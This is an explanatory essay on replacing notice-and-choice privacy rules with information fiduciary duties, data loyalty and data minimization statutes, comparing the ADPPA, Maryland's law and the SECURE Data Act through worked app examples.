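# Alternatives to notice-and-choice: information fiduciaries, duties of loyalty, data minimization and their AI counterparts

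## Why consent fails to protect privacy, and what could replace it

Notice-and-choice is the privacy rule under which a company may collect and use personal data as long as it disclosed the practice and the person agreed or did not opt out. Most consumer privacy law in the United States works this way. Since the early 2000s legal scholars, and later some legislators, have proposed replacing it with substantive duties, which are legal limits on what a company may do regardless of what the user agreed to. Some proposals, such as the legal scholar Jack Balkin's "information fiduciaries" and the duty of data loyalty, borrow from the law governing doctors, lawyers and trustees. Others, such as data minimization, limit what data a company may collect. Their supporters all believe that a click on "I agree" is too weak to justify how companies collect and use personal data.

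### How notice-and-choice works

A company posts a privacy policy describing what it does with data, often linked from the bottom of a web page. Anyone who keeps using the service, or doesn't opt out of the uses the company lets people refuse, counts as having consented. Solove (2024) points out in *Murky Consent* that this includes people who never opened the policy. The only choice may be to take the service or do without it.

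If a shopping app's policy says that the company shares purchase histories with "marketing partners", the sharing is generally permissible. If the policy had promised never to share them, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, could bring a case over the sharing, because the FTC Act bans deceptive trade practices and the agency treats a broken privacy promise as deception. A careful company therefore has reason to promise little and write broad disclosures. Some federal laws are stricter and require express consent, such as a parent's for collecting children's data or a patient's for certain uses of health records.

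Notice-and-choice began in the late 1990s as self-regulation, when companies started posting privacy policies voluntarily. The FTC endorsed the practice, writing in a 1998 report to Congress that users could exercise choice "by simply clicking a box on the computer screen". FTC enforcement gave the policies some force, but private lawsuits added little, since few customers sued and most of those suits faltered. In 1999 Congress wrote the model into the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which makes banks send customers a privacy notice and let them opt out of some data sharing. One survey that Solove cites found that 0.5% of bank customers had opted out. By 2023 about a dozen states had passed consumer privacy laws on the same pattern.

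The FTC has since gone beyond punishing companies that break their privacy promises. Khan, Levine and Nguyen (2025), in *After Notice and Choice*, defend the agency's greater use of its power over "unfair" practices, which lets it act against a harmful practice even if the company disclosed it. Lina Khan chaired the FTC until January 2025, but Angel (2026) analysed 112 official FTC materials from May 2018 to January 2025 and traces the roots of the change to before her term. The change also had some support from both parties. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in 2025 that two Republican commissioners had supported the legal thrust of the agency's case against Kochava, a data broker accused of selling location data. Because the change is one of enforcement policy, a later commission can reverse it. Khan and her co-authors call the agency's direction uncertain after the change of administration.

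### Three defects of consent

The most widely used terms for how consent fails come from law professors Richards and Hartzog in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019). They compare digital consent with an agreement made knowingly and freely between parties of equal bargaining power, and argue that it falls short when it is unwitting, coerced or incapacitated.

Unwitting consent comes from someone who does not know what they have agreed to. For example, a woman lets a weather app read her phone's location to show the local forecast, not knowing that the privacy policy also lets the developer sell a record of her movements. Coerced consent comes from someone who may understand the terms but cannot realistically refuse them, such as a father whose son's school sets homework only through one app. Incapacitated consent comes from someone who is not capable of giving it, such as a nine-year-old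 tapping through the sign-up screens of a game.

Unwitting consent is the best-documented problem. *Disconsents* (Pozen and Levinson, 2026) recounts an experiment in which people registered for a fake social network whose terms took their firstborn child as payment, and 98% failed to notice the clause. Another study found that only one or two in every thousand people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement. Reading everything would be impractical. *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* (Lemley, 2025) cites a Norwegian demonstration that the average smartphone came with more than 250,000 words of privacy policies, which would take nearly 17 hours to read at 250 words a minute. In 2008, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that reading every relevant policy would take a person more than 200 hours a year, a figure that writers on privacy quoted for years.

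The Annenberg School's *Americans Can't Consent* (2023) concluded that "informed consent at scale is a myth". It surveyed 2,014 US adults in fall 2022 on what they knew about the commercial use of their data, to test whether people have a fair idea of what companies do even if they skip the privacy policies.

People tell pollsters that privacy matters and then give their data away, a gap known as the privacy paradox. A sceptic may conclude that they do not care. Richards and Hartzog reply that the behaviour shows how easily companies can steer people, and is poor evidence of what people want. Lemley allows that indifference may play a part but thinks it more likely that people feel they have no choice. The Annenberg survey found both deep concern and resignation, though that finding alone would not settle the matter, since people can easily express concern in a survey. The firstborn experiment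 is harder for the sceptic to dismiss, because accepting a term they never saw does not show how much people mind it.

### An app sign-up, tested

Richards and Hartzog would keep consent, but they hold that it is most valid when requests for it are rare, the possible harms are easy to imagine, and people have reason to take the choice seriously. A patient's decision about an operation usually meets all three conditions. Consent becomes more suspect the further a request falls from these conditions.

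A free running app, for example, might have a sign-up screen with a box for an e-mail address, a "Continue" button, and small print saying that anyone who continues accepts the terms and privacy policy. The user then sees requests for access to location, motion data and notifications.

Requests for consent are frequent. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *Policy Principles for a Federal Data Privacy Framework in the United States*, Hartzog (2019) cited a count of about five permissions for the average app. At that rate, the owner of a phone with forty apps has faced some two hundred requests, on top of the privacy policies. The harms are also hard to picture. A runner can imagine a stranger learning where she lives from her routes, if someone prompts her to, but she is unlikely to imagine a broker combining those routes with her shopping and selling a guess about her health three years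 later. She also has little reason to take the choice seriously, because she wants to go for a run, reading the policy would take her half an hour, and she could not change a word of it if she disliked it. The sign-up fails on all three counts, and would do so even if the company had written its policy in good faith.

The conditions also cover only the person who clicks, though that person's data can reveal information about others. Hartzog gave the senators the example of relatives who send their DNA to a testing company. Their DNA overlaps with his, so the company learns something about him without needing his agreement. A user who uploads an address book to find friends likewise shares information about everyone in it. Better consent from the uploader would not fix this, because the other people still would not have agreed.

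### How far better consent would reach

The best reply to all this is that lawmakers have never seriously tried to make consent work. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer agree that existing mechanisms change people's legal position without their actual consent. But they object that most critics offer no morally defensible theory of consent and show little interest in plausible ways to improve it. A law could, for example, require short notices in plain words, or make agreement count only if the person had shown that they understood a few important terms. It could also make privacy the default, so that a company would need an active "yes" before doing anything unexpected.

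The case for changing the default is stronger. If only one bank customer in two hundred opts out of data sharing, a default of no sharing might protect nearly everyone without any effort on their part. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation partly takes this approach. Where a company relies on consent, the regulation requires that consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, rules out pre-ticked boxes, and lets people withdraw consent later. Solove considers this far better than the American approach.

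But the company designs the consent screen and can ask again after a refusal. Hartzog compares this to a child asking for candy until the worn-down parent finds it easier to give in. Asking for consent separately each time also multiplies the requests, and people stop considering any of them. Corren (2023) proposes that regulators account for this "consent burden" on individuals, as they routinely account for the regulatory burden on firms.

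Clearer notices have a different limit, because a short notice leaves out most of what matters about a complicated practice and few people will read a long one. One study that Solove cites found that making people click "I agree" beside the terms raised readership by only 1%. Solove imagines an "accept" button that stays grey until the user has had time to read the text, but says a wait of fifteen to thirty minutes would be a nonstarter. Even a diligent reader would have to guess what an algorithm will infer from the data, since experts cannot fully predict it either.

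Repairing consent would therefore help in only a narrow set of cases. It could help with unwitting consent when people are rarely asked and can easily see the consequences, such as when they decide whether to publish their running routes. It does little for the father who needs the homework app or for the nine-year-old, and nothing for the relative whose DNA is already in the database. Notices may still be worth having for other reasons. In *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, Susser (2019) argues that privacy disclosures are valuable even if the consent frameworks around them are not, and a journalist or regulator can use a policy that no customer has opened.

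Abandoning consent altogether would also create problems. Some people want to trade their data for a discount, or to let an app track their location because they find the service useful. A government that decided every such question in advance would be managing a great deal of ordinary life. Solove proposes a compromise in which consent authorizes only a weak licence to use data, subject to four duties: to obtain consent appropriately, to respect people's reasonable expectations, to be loyal to them, and to avoid unreasonable risk.

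### What a doctor or a lawyer owes

The duties that Solove and others have in mind already exist elsewhere in law. A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act for another person who depends on them. In 1928 Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the law holds a trustee, one kind of fiduciary, to "something stricter than the morals of the market place". Lawyers and stockbrokers are also fiduciaries, and courts have likened doctors to them. The list is not fixed, as Solove explains on the Privacy + Security Blog. Courts look for a gap in power and knowledge between the two sides, and ask whether one entrusted its affairs to the other. A patient cannot check a diagnosis and has to reveal embarrassing facts to get one, so ordinary bargaining would protect the patient badly.

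Three of the duties matter most for data. A duty of care requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking the patient's allergies breaches it. A duty of confidentiality forbids disclosing what someone has entrusted or using it in ways that betray their trust. Patients have successfully sued doctors who breached this duty, and in a 1965 case, *Hammonds v. Aetna*, a court held an insurance company liable for inducing a doctor to do so. A duty of loyalty forbids putting one's own interests ahead of those of the person one serves. A doctor who passes over a better drug for one whose maker pays a commission breaches that duty, even if the drug is safe and the patient's information stays private. Much of what worries critics of the data economy resembles the commission case, in that a company keeps a customer's data secure and shares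 it with no outsider but uses it against the customer.

Duties of loyalty and care are open standards. They state an aim and leave a court or regulator to decide later whether particular conduct met it. A fixed rule specifies in advance what a company must or must not do. For data, a standard might require a company to act in its users' best interests, while a rule might forbid it to sell location records or require it to delete them after thirty days. Rules are easier to obey and enforce, but they cover only what the drafters thought of, and companies can design around them. A standard can cover harmful practices invented after it was written, though an honest company may not learn what it requires until someone sues. Critics have called duties of data loyalty hopelessly vague for this reason. In *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, Hartzog and Richards (2022) respond by combining a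 general duty with more specific rules for particular contexts, such as data collection and attempts to influence users.

If users can waive a duty with a click, whatever form the duty takes, every company will add a waiver to its terms and the law will be back at notice-and-choice. Product warranties show how this happens. US commercial law gives buyers an implied warranty that goods are fit for ordinary use, but lets sellers disclaim it in conspicuous language. Sellers print the disclaimer in large letters, buyers do not read it, and, as Lemley notes, courts regularly enforce such terms. For this reason, Hartzog urged the Senate to make the new duties non-waivable.

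A total ban on waiver would prevent some bargains that people knowingly want, such as a discount in exchange for data. Professional ethics offers a model for exceptions. A lawyer with a conflict of interest may sometimes continue if the client agrees, but must first explain the particular conflict and its risks, and some conflicts are too serious for any client to accept. Unlike tapping "Continue" on the running app, this kind of waiver comes close to meeting Richards and Hartzog's three conditions: the request is unusual, the danger is spelled out, and the client has reason to think hard before answering.

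## Making companies loyal to their users: information fiduciaries and data loyalty

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has argued since 2014 that online companies should owe their users some of the duties a lawyer owes a client. Other scholars had looked to fiduciary law before him, including Ian Kerr in 2001 and Solove in 2004, but legislators took up Balkin's version. Even David Pozen, one of its main critics, called it "enormously influential" in *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019), noting interest from both parties in Congress and supportive remarks from Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg.

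### Balkin's argument

*Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014) argues that companies should owe duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to users who depend on them as clients depend on doctors, lawyers and accountants. The law already forbids these professionals from using what they learn from clients against those clients. A social media company records what people click, whom they know and how long they stay on a page, while they see almost nothing of what it does with those records. They also depend on the service, and the company encourages them to trust it. Balkin calls companies that create this kind of dependence information fiduciaries.

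Information fiduciaries would owe lighter duties than doctors do. Balkin writes in *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* (2018) that "Facebook is not your doctor or lawyer," and that a company does not breach its duty merely by offering a free service in return for data and targeted advertising. He opposes banning such advertising, but it constantly tempts companies to profit at their users' expense, and the duty of loyalty is meant to restrain them. A company could not use what it knows about people to addict them to its service or manipulate them. Balkin defines manipulation as preying on someone's emotional weaknesses and ignorance to benefit oneself at that person's expense.

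A company would also have to limit data sharing to recipients who accept the same duties, so the obligations would "run with the data". Balkin illustrates this with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. A researcher working for the firm gathered Facebook data through a personality quiz. About 300,000 people logged in to take it, and Facebook let him collect data on their friends too, an estimated 87 million people. The firm used the data to build psychological profiles for political advertising. In Balkin's view, Facebook breached all three duties because it did not vet the researcher properly, did not bind him to protect the data, and let outsiders manipulate its users for profit.

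These duties would apply regardless of a company's privacy policy. Balkin considers this the main difference from the European Union's data protection regulation, which still relies heavily on consent. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 also relies largely on consent, even though it calls companies that decide how to use personal data "data fiduciaries".

### The paid detour

Balkin and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain give the best-known illustration in *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* (2016). In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Would You Be Tempted By This 'Grand Bargain' On Privacy?*, they write that Google Maps should not recommend driving past an IHOP pancake restaurant as the "best route" from an airport to a meeting just because IHOP paid it $20.

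Suppose the quickest route takes twenty minutes and the one past IHOP takes twenty-four. If IHOP paid the company to recommend the longer route to a driver who was relying on its advice, the company breached its duty of loyalty, like a doctor who prescribes a drug for the commission. This is true even if its terms of service say that commercial partners can influence results. The company did not breach a duty of care or confidentiality, because the longer road is just as safe and IHOP learns nothing about the trip.

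If the app recommended the twenty-minute route and showed the restaurant as a labelled advertisement, the driver would know what was paid for, and Balkin would have no objection. If both routes took twenty minutes, the driver would lose nothing, so the payment would not meet Balkin's definition of manipulation. Traditional fiduciary law is usually stricter and requires a fiduciary to avoid the conflict of interest itself, because a company that takes such payments will be tempted to recommend a longer detour next time.

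The map case is easy because the suggested route can be compared with the quickest one. A social media feed has no such benchmark. If a company ranks posts to keep people scrolling, a court would have to decide what a loyal ranking would have looked like, and users who enjoy the feed might disagree with the court.

### Would the duties survive the First Amendment?

Balkin designed the theory partly to solve a constitutional problem. The First Amendment protects the sharing of true information, so a company can challenge a privacy law as a restriction on speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling doctors' prescribing records for marketing without the doctors' consent.

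Balkin's solution starts from the fact that a stranger who hears a secret on the street may publish it, but a doctor who hears it from a patient may not. The patient can sue without violating the doctor's freedom of speech. Balkin infers that information gained in a fiduciary relationship lies outside the public discussion that the First Amendment protects most strongly. He also argues that a legislature may recognize new fiduciary relationships. Some fiduciary obligations arose long after the First Amendment's ratification in 1791, so he argues that the test cannot be historical and should instead be whether people have to trust online companies in much the same way as they trust professionals. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015) applies the same reasoning to police searches. If users can reasonably expect a company not to betray them, the government should need a warrant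 for at least some of the data they share with it.

The most influential critique of the theory is Pozen and Lina Khan's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), published two years before Khan became chair of the FTC. Among other things, they doubt that the theory would do much to help privacy laws survive First Amendment challenges. A court that regards data sales as ordinary speech may reject the comparison with doctors, while a court more open to regulation might uphold a privacy statute that doesn't rely on it.

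This objection is partly right. The doctor comparison supports limits on disclosing data or using it against the person it describes, but it gives less support to rules about how a company ranks posts, since Balkin himself holds that the First Amendment protects a platform's decisions about what to show. A ban on addictive feeds would fall between these cases, and until courts rule on such a law, Balkin's argument is only a prediction of how they would rule.

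### Richards and Hartzog's duty of loyalty

Richards and Hartzog borrow from fiduciary law but propose new rules suited to the imbalance between people and platforms. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), they identified self-dealing as the central problem. They then drafted a model state law with Jordan Francis, published in *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (2023).

Its general rule bars companies from handling data or designing technology in ways that conflict with the best interests of "trusting parties", the people who entrust them with their data or online experiences. A conflict exists when the company's share of the benefits is out of proportion to the risk those people bear, individually or collectively. The company may still profit from data, as long as the profit does not depend on exposing users to disproportionate risk.

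This duty extends only as far as people have made themselves vulnerable to the company. Google does not have to remind Android users to brush their teeth, though a dental app might, and neither could sell users' data to insurers who might use it against them. The duty also uses a reasonable person's standard for best interests, so a company does not have to guess each user's preferences.

A judge would still have to weigh unlike things, such as a company's advertising revenue against a user's risk of being stalked. Even the threshold is uncertain. The authors' commentary at one point quotes the test as "significantly disproportionate", but the statutory text omits "significantly", which could decide a close case. They call the general duty "relatively weak" and rely on five sets of stricter rules to reinforce it. Applied to the running app from the previous section, these would work as follows:

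- **Collection.** The app could collect only data strictly necessary for the service the runner requested, or for a legitimate interest that does not conflict with hers. It could record her location during a run but would struggle to justify copying her address book.
- **Personalization.** It could advertise its own products to her, but could not target advertisements using her activity on other companies' sites and apps.
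- **Gatekeeping.** It could pass her routes to another firm only if the collection rule allowed it and the firm agreed by contract to follow the same law. She could enforce that contract herself.
- **Influencing.** It could not exploit predictable biases to steer her, or choose default data settings that favour the company over her.
- **Mediation.** If runners could follow one another, the developer would need reasonable procedures against foreseeable harassment and addictive use, with privacy controls set to the most protective level by default.

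Consent is not part of the test. Richards and colleagues compare this to food safety law, under which shoppers choose what to eat but cannot consent to unsafe food. A runner could still choose her app and its settings, but she could not waive the duty or agree in advance to arbitration. If the developer broke the rules, she could sue for its profits from the breach. This remedy matters because privacy harms are often hard to value in money.

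The law would leave much uncovered. It exempts companies with average annual revenue of up to $41 million if they handle the data of no more than 200,000 people and are not data brokers. Only trusting parties can sue for disloyalty, so Hartzog could not bring such a claim against the DNA company that learned about him from his relatives' samples. The authors acknowledge that data brokers and advertising networks with no direct relationship to the people they track would need further rules.

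The model law is stricter than Balkin's 2018 proposal. Balkin would allow targeted advertising and mainly forbid companies to betray their users, whereas Richards and colleagues would ban advertising based on tracking across different companies' services. For doubtful cases, Balkin and Zittrain suggest that Congress offer companies protection from state regulation if they accept fiduciary duties. The model law would bind every company it covers, with or without the company's agreement.

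### When a company sells its users' data

Bankruptcy is a hard test of any privacy promise, because the company that made it may soon cease to exist. Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, October 2026). Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, November 2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company announced that a buyer had won the auction for its platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said user data would move with the service, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

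Under current bankruptcy law, how easily a company can sell its users' most intimate conversations may depend on a privacy policy clause that hardly anyone read. If the policy promised not to transfer personal data to outsiders, the Bankruptcy Code bars a sale that would break the promise unless a court approves it after the appointment of a privacy ombudsman. If the policy reserved a right to transfer data in a sale or bankruptcy, as such policies commonly do, that safeguard does not apply.

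Under Balkin's theory the wording would matter much less. Character.AI could transfer the chats only to a buyer that accepted the same duties, and the buyer could not use them to manipulate the people who wrote them, even under new terms of service. The model law would go further by limiting which chats could be sold. The buyer might need the chats of someone who still uses the service, but it would be hard to show a strict need for those of someone who left two years ago. Users could also enforce the buyer's promises directly, and adults would have the same protection as teenagers.

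Neither version would necessarily block the sale. The buyer could keep the service running but would probably bid less for data it could not freely exploit, so creditors might bear part of the cost.

### Can a company be loyal to users and shareholders?

Khan and Pozen's best-known objection is that directors of companies such as Facebook already owe duties to shareholders. In their summary for the LPE Project, they warn of "deeply divided loyalties", since what helps users will often hurt shareholders.

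Andrew Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), replies that Khan and Pozen confuse the duties a company would owe its users with the duties its directors already owe under corporate law. In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, directors must pursue profit within the law, so they may not order the company to break the law even if it would be profitable. Tuch points to Goldman Sachs and the asset manager BlackRock, which act as fiduciaries for clients while their directors serve shareholders. Khan and Pozen had reported that Balkin expected lawmakers to curtail duties to shareholders, but Balkin, in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), argues that the two sets of duties are compatible.

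In *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, Serwin, Richards and colleagues (2026) argue that Delaware law already contains a duty of data loyalty. Directors must oversee their company's central risks, and for a company that depends on personal data, those risks include misuse and loss of the data. If Congress gave users a right to loyalty, directors who ignored it would expose the company to liability and could breach their own duty.

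Legal support for an existing duty is thin. Serwin and colleagues acknowledge that no Delaware court has directly recognized one. Delaware judges dismissed shareholder suits over cyberattacks at Marriott and SolarWinds, though they remarked that cybersecurity deserves a board's attention. Those cases concerned failures to protect data, whereas the fiduciary proposals mainly address companies that deliberately exploit it. The duty would also be owed to the company, so directors could comply while approving a profitable practice that harmed users, as long as it was lawful and unlikely to hurt the company. But the defence of information fiduciaries does not need this theory, because Tuch's reply is enough to defeat the shareholder objection as a matter of law.

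The objection about business models is harder to answer. Facebook's paying customers are advertisers, so Khan and Pozen see little economic reason for it to put users first. Balkin had also ruled out dismantling targeted advertising. Tuch responds that the temptation to exploit people is often the reason for imposing fiduciary duties. He adds that if a strict duty forced companies to change fundamentally, critics who want such change should welcome it. Solove, writing on TeachPrivacy, says that Khan and Pozen took the idea "far too literally", since he had meant to adapt concepts from fiduciary law rather than apply it directly.

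These replies work for a strong duty but do little to defend a weak one. Balkin wrote in 2018 that companies "may not act like con artists". Pozen told the *Los Angeles Review of Books* that state and federal laws already prohibit unfair, deceptive and fraudulent practices. A duty that prohibited only such conduct would add little. To add more, it would have to restrict how companies make money. Balkin had accepted this by 2020, when he wrote that the fiduciary model would transform business models.

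In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to get permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. As Serwin and colleagues recount, Meta, Facebook's parent company, told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022 revenue. Meta then rebuilt its advertising system to use less individual data. A legal ban could cost more than a permission prompt, but Meta's response suggests that a company funded by advertising can adapt to losing much of this data.

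### Would loyalty distract from structural reform?

Khan and Pozen's last objection is political. They fear that the fiduciary idea invites "an enervating complacency" about the power of large platforms and, if pursued seriously, would "cannibalize rather than complement" stronger measures. Khan has elsewhere examined the case for separating the businesses that dominant platforms combine.

Balkin supports stronger antitrust enforcement and sees no conflict between it and fiduciary duties. He argues that even twelve competing Facebooks would each be tempted to exploit their users' data. Conversely, a monopoly that treated its users loyally could still shut out competitors. Legislators could adopt both kinds of reform, but they have limited time and political support, and companies may prefer whichever costs them less.

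The danger is greatest in Balkin and Zittrain's proposed bargain, which would exempt companies that accepted fiduciary duties from a wide range of state and local laws. A company might gladly trade strict state rules for a broad federal standard that courts would take years to define. The model law offers no such trade, and the industry has not treated data loyalty as a way to avoid stricter rules. Serwin and colleagues describe technology lobbyists trying to persuade state legislators that such duties are radical and hostile to business.

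## Limiting data by statute: minimization rules and the American Data Privacy and Protection Act

A duty of loyalty leaves a court to work out what a user's best interests required, while a data minimization rule raises the narrower question of whether the company needed the data for a given purpose. The answer does not depend on whether anyone read a privacy policy, and a regulator can often find it by looking at how the service works. A flashlight app, for instance, can switch on a light without the phone's location. Limits on collection also reduce the amount of data a company could later leak or sell.

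Minimization would not replace a duty of loyalty. The map app with the paid detour needed the driver's location to give any directions at all, so a limit on data would probably not have prevented the detour. But minimization can bind companies that a duty of loyalty may miss, such as data brokers, because it applies whether or not anyone trusted the company. How strict a minimization rule is depends largely on who chooses the purpose the data is collected for.

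### What the ADPPA would have allowed

The most developed federal attempt was the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), or ADPPA. Section 101 bars a company from collecting, processing or transferring personal data beyond what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a specific product or service the person requested, or to serve one of 17 purposes listed in the bill.

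Most of the listed purposes are routine, such as billing, shipping, security, fraud prevention and product recalls, but others give companies more room. A company may use data it already holds to improve the product it collected the data for. It may also advertise its own products to people aged 17 and over, and show targeted advertising to those who have not opted out. The bill directed the FTC to issue guidance on what counts as necessary, taking into account the company's size and the sensitivity and volume of its data.

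Section 101 opens a title headed "Duty of Loyalty", but the title does not include the open standard that Richards and Hartzog proposed, which would require companies to act in their users' best interests. It instead sets fairly specific rules. These require companies to minimize data and build privacy safeguards into products, restrict particular kinds of data, and ban retaliation against people who use their rights under the act, for example by charging them more.

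The strictest of these rules cover 16 categories of sensitive data, including health information, precise location, private messages, address books and records of a person's activity across other companies' websites. A company may collect or process such data only where "strictly necessary" for the requested service or for most of the listed purposes, not including advertising. The bill therefore allows targeted advertising, but not with the cross-site browsing records that much of it relies on.

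### Where the bill still relied on consent

Under the bill, a user's consent could allow a company to transfer sensitive data to a third party, but it could not lift the limits on collecting that data. The company would have to ask for consent in a separate, plainly worded request, make refusing at least as easy as accepting, and not treat continued use of the service as consent. Even with consent, the transfer would apparently have to pass the general necessity test.

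For less sensitive data, people would have to opt out of transfers to third parties and of targeted advertising. Few bank customers ever used the opt-out that Congress gave them in 1999. The ADPPA tried to make opting out easier by providing for a single mechanism that would apply to many companies at once.

The bill also relied on users to act when a company went bankrupt. The company could transfer its data, including sensitive data, to a buyer if it first told each user the buyer's name and gave them a reasonable opportunity to request deletion. If Character.AI had gone bankrupt, a user who missed the notice would have lost that opportunity, although the minimization rule would also have bound the buyer.

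### Impact assessments for algorithms

Section 207 covers AI and similarly complex software that uses personal data to make or support decisions, including which posts or products to show someone. Its heaviest obligation is an annual impact assessment, which a company would have to write if it used an algorithm that posed a "consequential risk of harm". This obligation would apply only to companies with at least $250 million in annual revenue that handle data on more than five million people or devices, and sensitive data on more than 200,000.

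The assessment would cover the algorithm's design, training data and outputs, and whether the algorithm was necessary and proportionate to its purpose. It would also cover the company's steps to prevent harm to minors, unfair denial of housing, jobs or credit, and unequal effects by race, sex or disability. Developers of algorithms meant for consequential decisions would also have to evaluate the design and training data before release. A large rental website that built its own tenant-screening software would have to complete both the assessment and the pre-release evaluation.

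Companies would send these assessments to the FTC within 30 days but could choose whether to publish a summary. An assessment would not itself require a company to withdraw a harmful algorithm, though a neighbouring rule would prohibit using data in ways that discriminate in access to goods and services. Because the FTC could use an assessment to enforce the act, companies would also have some reason to write cautiously about their own failings.

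### Enforcement, and why the bill stalled

The FTC, state attorneys general and state privacy agencies could all enforce the act. Starting two years after it took effect, individuals could also sue for compensation, a court order and legal fees. The bill did not offer them a fixed sum per violation, so anyone seeking money would have to prove a loss. Although consent could no longer authorize excessive collection, adults who had accepted an arbitration clause would usually have to arbitrate instead of suing, because the bill voided such clauses only for minors and for claims involving physical harm or gender-based or partner violence.

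The committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) reported that commentators saw novel compromises on two issues that had blocked earlier bills, preemption of state law and the private right of action. Both issues still drew objections. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that the bill would displace stronger protections in California, her home state. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, considered its enforcement provisions too weak. The House committee filed its report on December 30, 2022, days before that Congress ended, and the full House never voted. A successor, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, did not become law either.

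In February 2023 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told Maryland legislators that it had turned the ADPPA, which it called "bipartisan consensus language," into a model state bill (EPIC, 2023). Maryland adopted similar limits the next year.

### One food-delivery app under three laws

The ADPPA would have allowed a food-delivery app to track a customer's precise location at all hours, collect her entire address book, or use all her data for advertising only if doing so was necessary to deliver the meal she ordered or for a purpose listed in the bill.

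The *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* lets companies collect only data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to a product or service the consumer requested, and sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary for that product or service, as the law firm Hinshaw explains in *Maryland Legislature Passes Comprehensive Data Privacy Bill*. The act also bans all sales of sensitive data, which the law firm Davis+Gilbert describes as a first for a state privacy law.

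In April 2026 Representative John Joyce and eight other House Republicans introduced the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), or SECURE Data Act. It limits collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for each purpose the company has disclosed.

| The app wants | ADPPA (2022 bill) | Maryland (in force) | SECURE Data Act (2026 bill) |
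|---|---|---|---|
| Precise location | Only when strictly necessary for the order or a purpose such as fraud prevention | Only when strictly necessary for the order; the app may not sell it | For any disclosed purpose that requires it, if she consents |
| Address book | Sensitive, so the same strict test applies | Not listed as sensitive; only what her request reasonably requires | Not listed as sensitive; whatever the disclosed purpose requires, without separate consent |
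| Advertising | May draw on her order history unless she opts out, but not on location or contacts | May draw on her order history, but not on location | May draw on all three after disclosure, with consent for location; she can opt out of ads based on cross-site tracking |

Under the ADPPA and Maryland's law, a food delivery app could argue that it needs a customer's live location to bring a meal to a park bench. The argument is weaker when she is at home and can type in her address, and it fails once she has the food. Exactly when collection is allowed is unclear because, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out, Maryland's act does not define "reasonably necessary" or "strictly necessary".

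The ADPPA's wording also helps the people in her address book. The rule depends on what product "the individual to whom the data pertains" requested, and her friends requested nothing. To use their data, the app would have to rely on a listed purpose, such as completing an order she wanted to send to one of them.

Under the SECURE Data Act, the company itself defines the purpose for collecting data. If its privacy notice says that it uses contacts "to suggest group orders and improve our marketing", it can argue that it needs the whole address book, because it can't suggest orders with people whose names it doesn't have. The more broadly a company describes its purposes, the more data counts as necessary. The effective limit is again disclosure, so the customer must again read the notice or go without the app.

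Connecticut already has a similar rule. In a 2024 report, the state's attorney general called the rule an "exploitable standard" and asked legislators to adopt Maryland's approach instead. EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, quotes the report in *America needs a strong privacy law. The SECURE Data Act isn't it* (2026).

The disclosed-purpose test does set some limits. The law firm K&L Gates, in *Is America Finally Getting a National Data Privacy Law* (2026), expects it to curb excessive collection and unexpected later uses. If the app's notice mentioned only deliveries, copying the address book would break the law. But the FTC and state attorneys general would have to give the company 45 days to correct a violation before suing. The company could delete the contacts, rewrite the notice and start collecting again.

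The bill also exempts internal research to develop or improve "a product, service, or technology", so the delivery company could apparently use its customers' orders to develop something unrelated to food. The ADPPA's equivalent exemption covered only the product for which a company had collected the data.

### The case for lighter limits and one national rule

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, prefers the SECURE Data Act. ITIF's *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* argues that minimization is expensive because it limits data access, sharing and use, and that stricter versions cost more. This concern is serious because companies often discover valuable uses for data after collecting it. A delivery company might notice that several customers of one restaurant had asked for refunds because they fell ill. A strict rule may discourage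 such discoveries, or at least make the company ask a lawyer first, even with exceptions like the ADPPA's for product improvement and public-interest research.

ITIF also points out that most state privacy laws, in both Republican and Democratic states, use the "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" wording. A national law with the same wording would require little more of companies that already comply with those laws. It would also protect people in states with no privacy law and spare firms the cost of tracking a different statute in each state. Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act could reduce compliance costs and improve consistency* likewise supports the bill as a move toward a uniform standard.

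The ADPPA required consent for many transfers of sensitive data but limited its collection to what was necessary, whatever the user had agreed to. The SECURE Data Act relies on consent for both collection and transfer. ITIF describes all three federal bills as requiring opt-in consent for sensitive data, which understates how far they differ.

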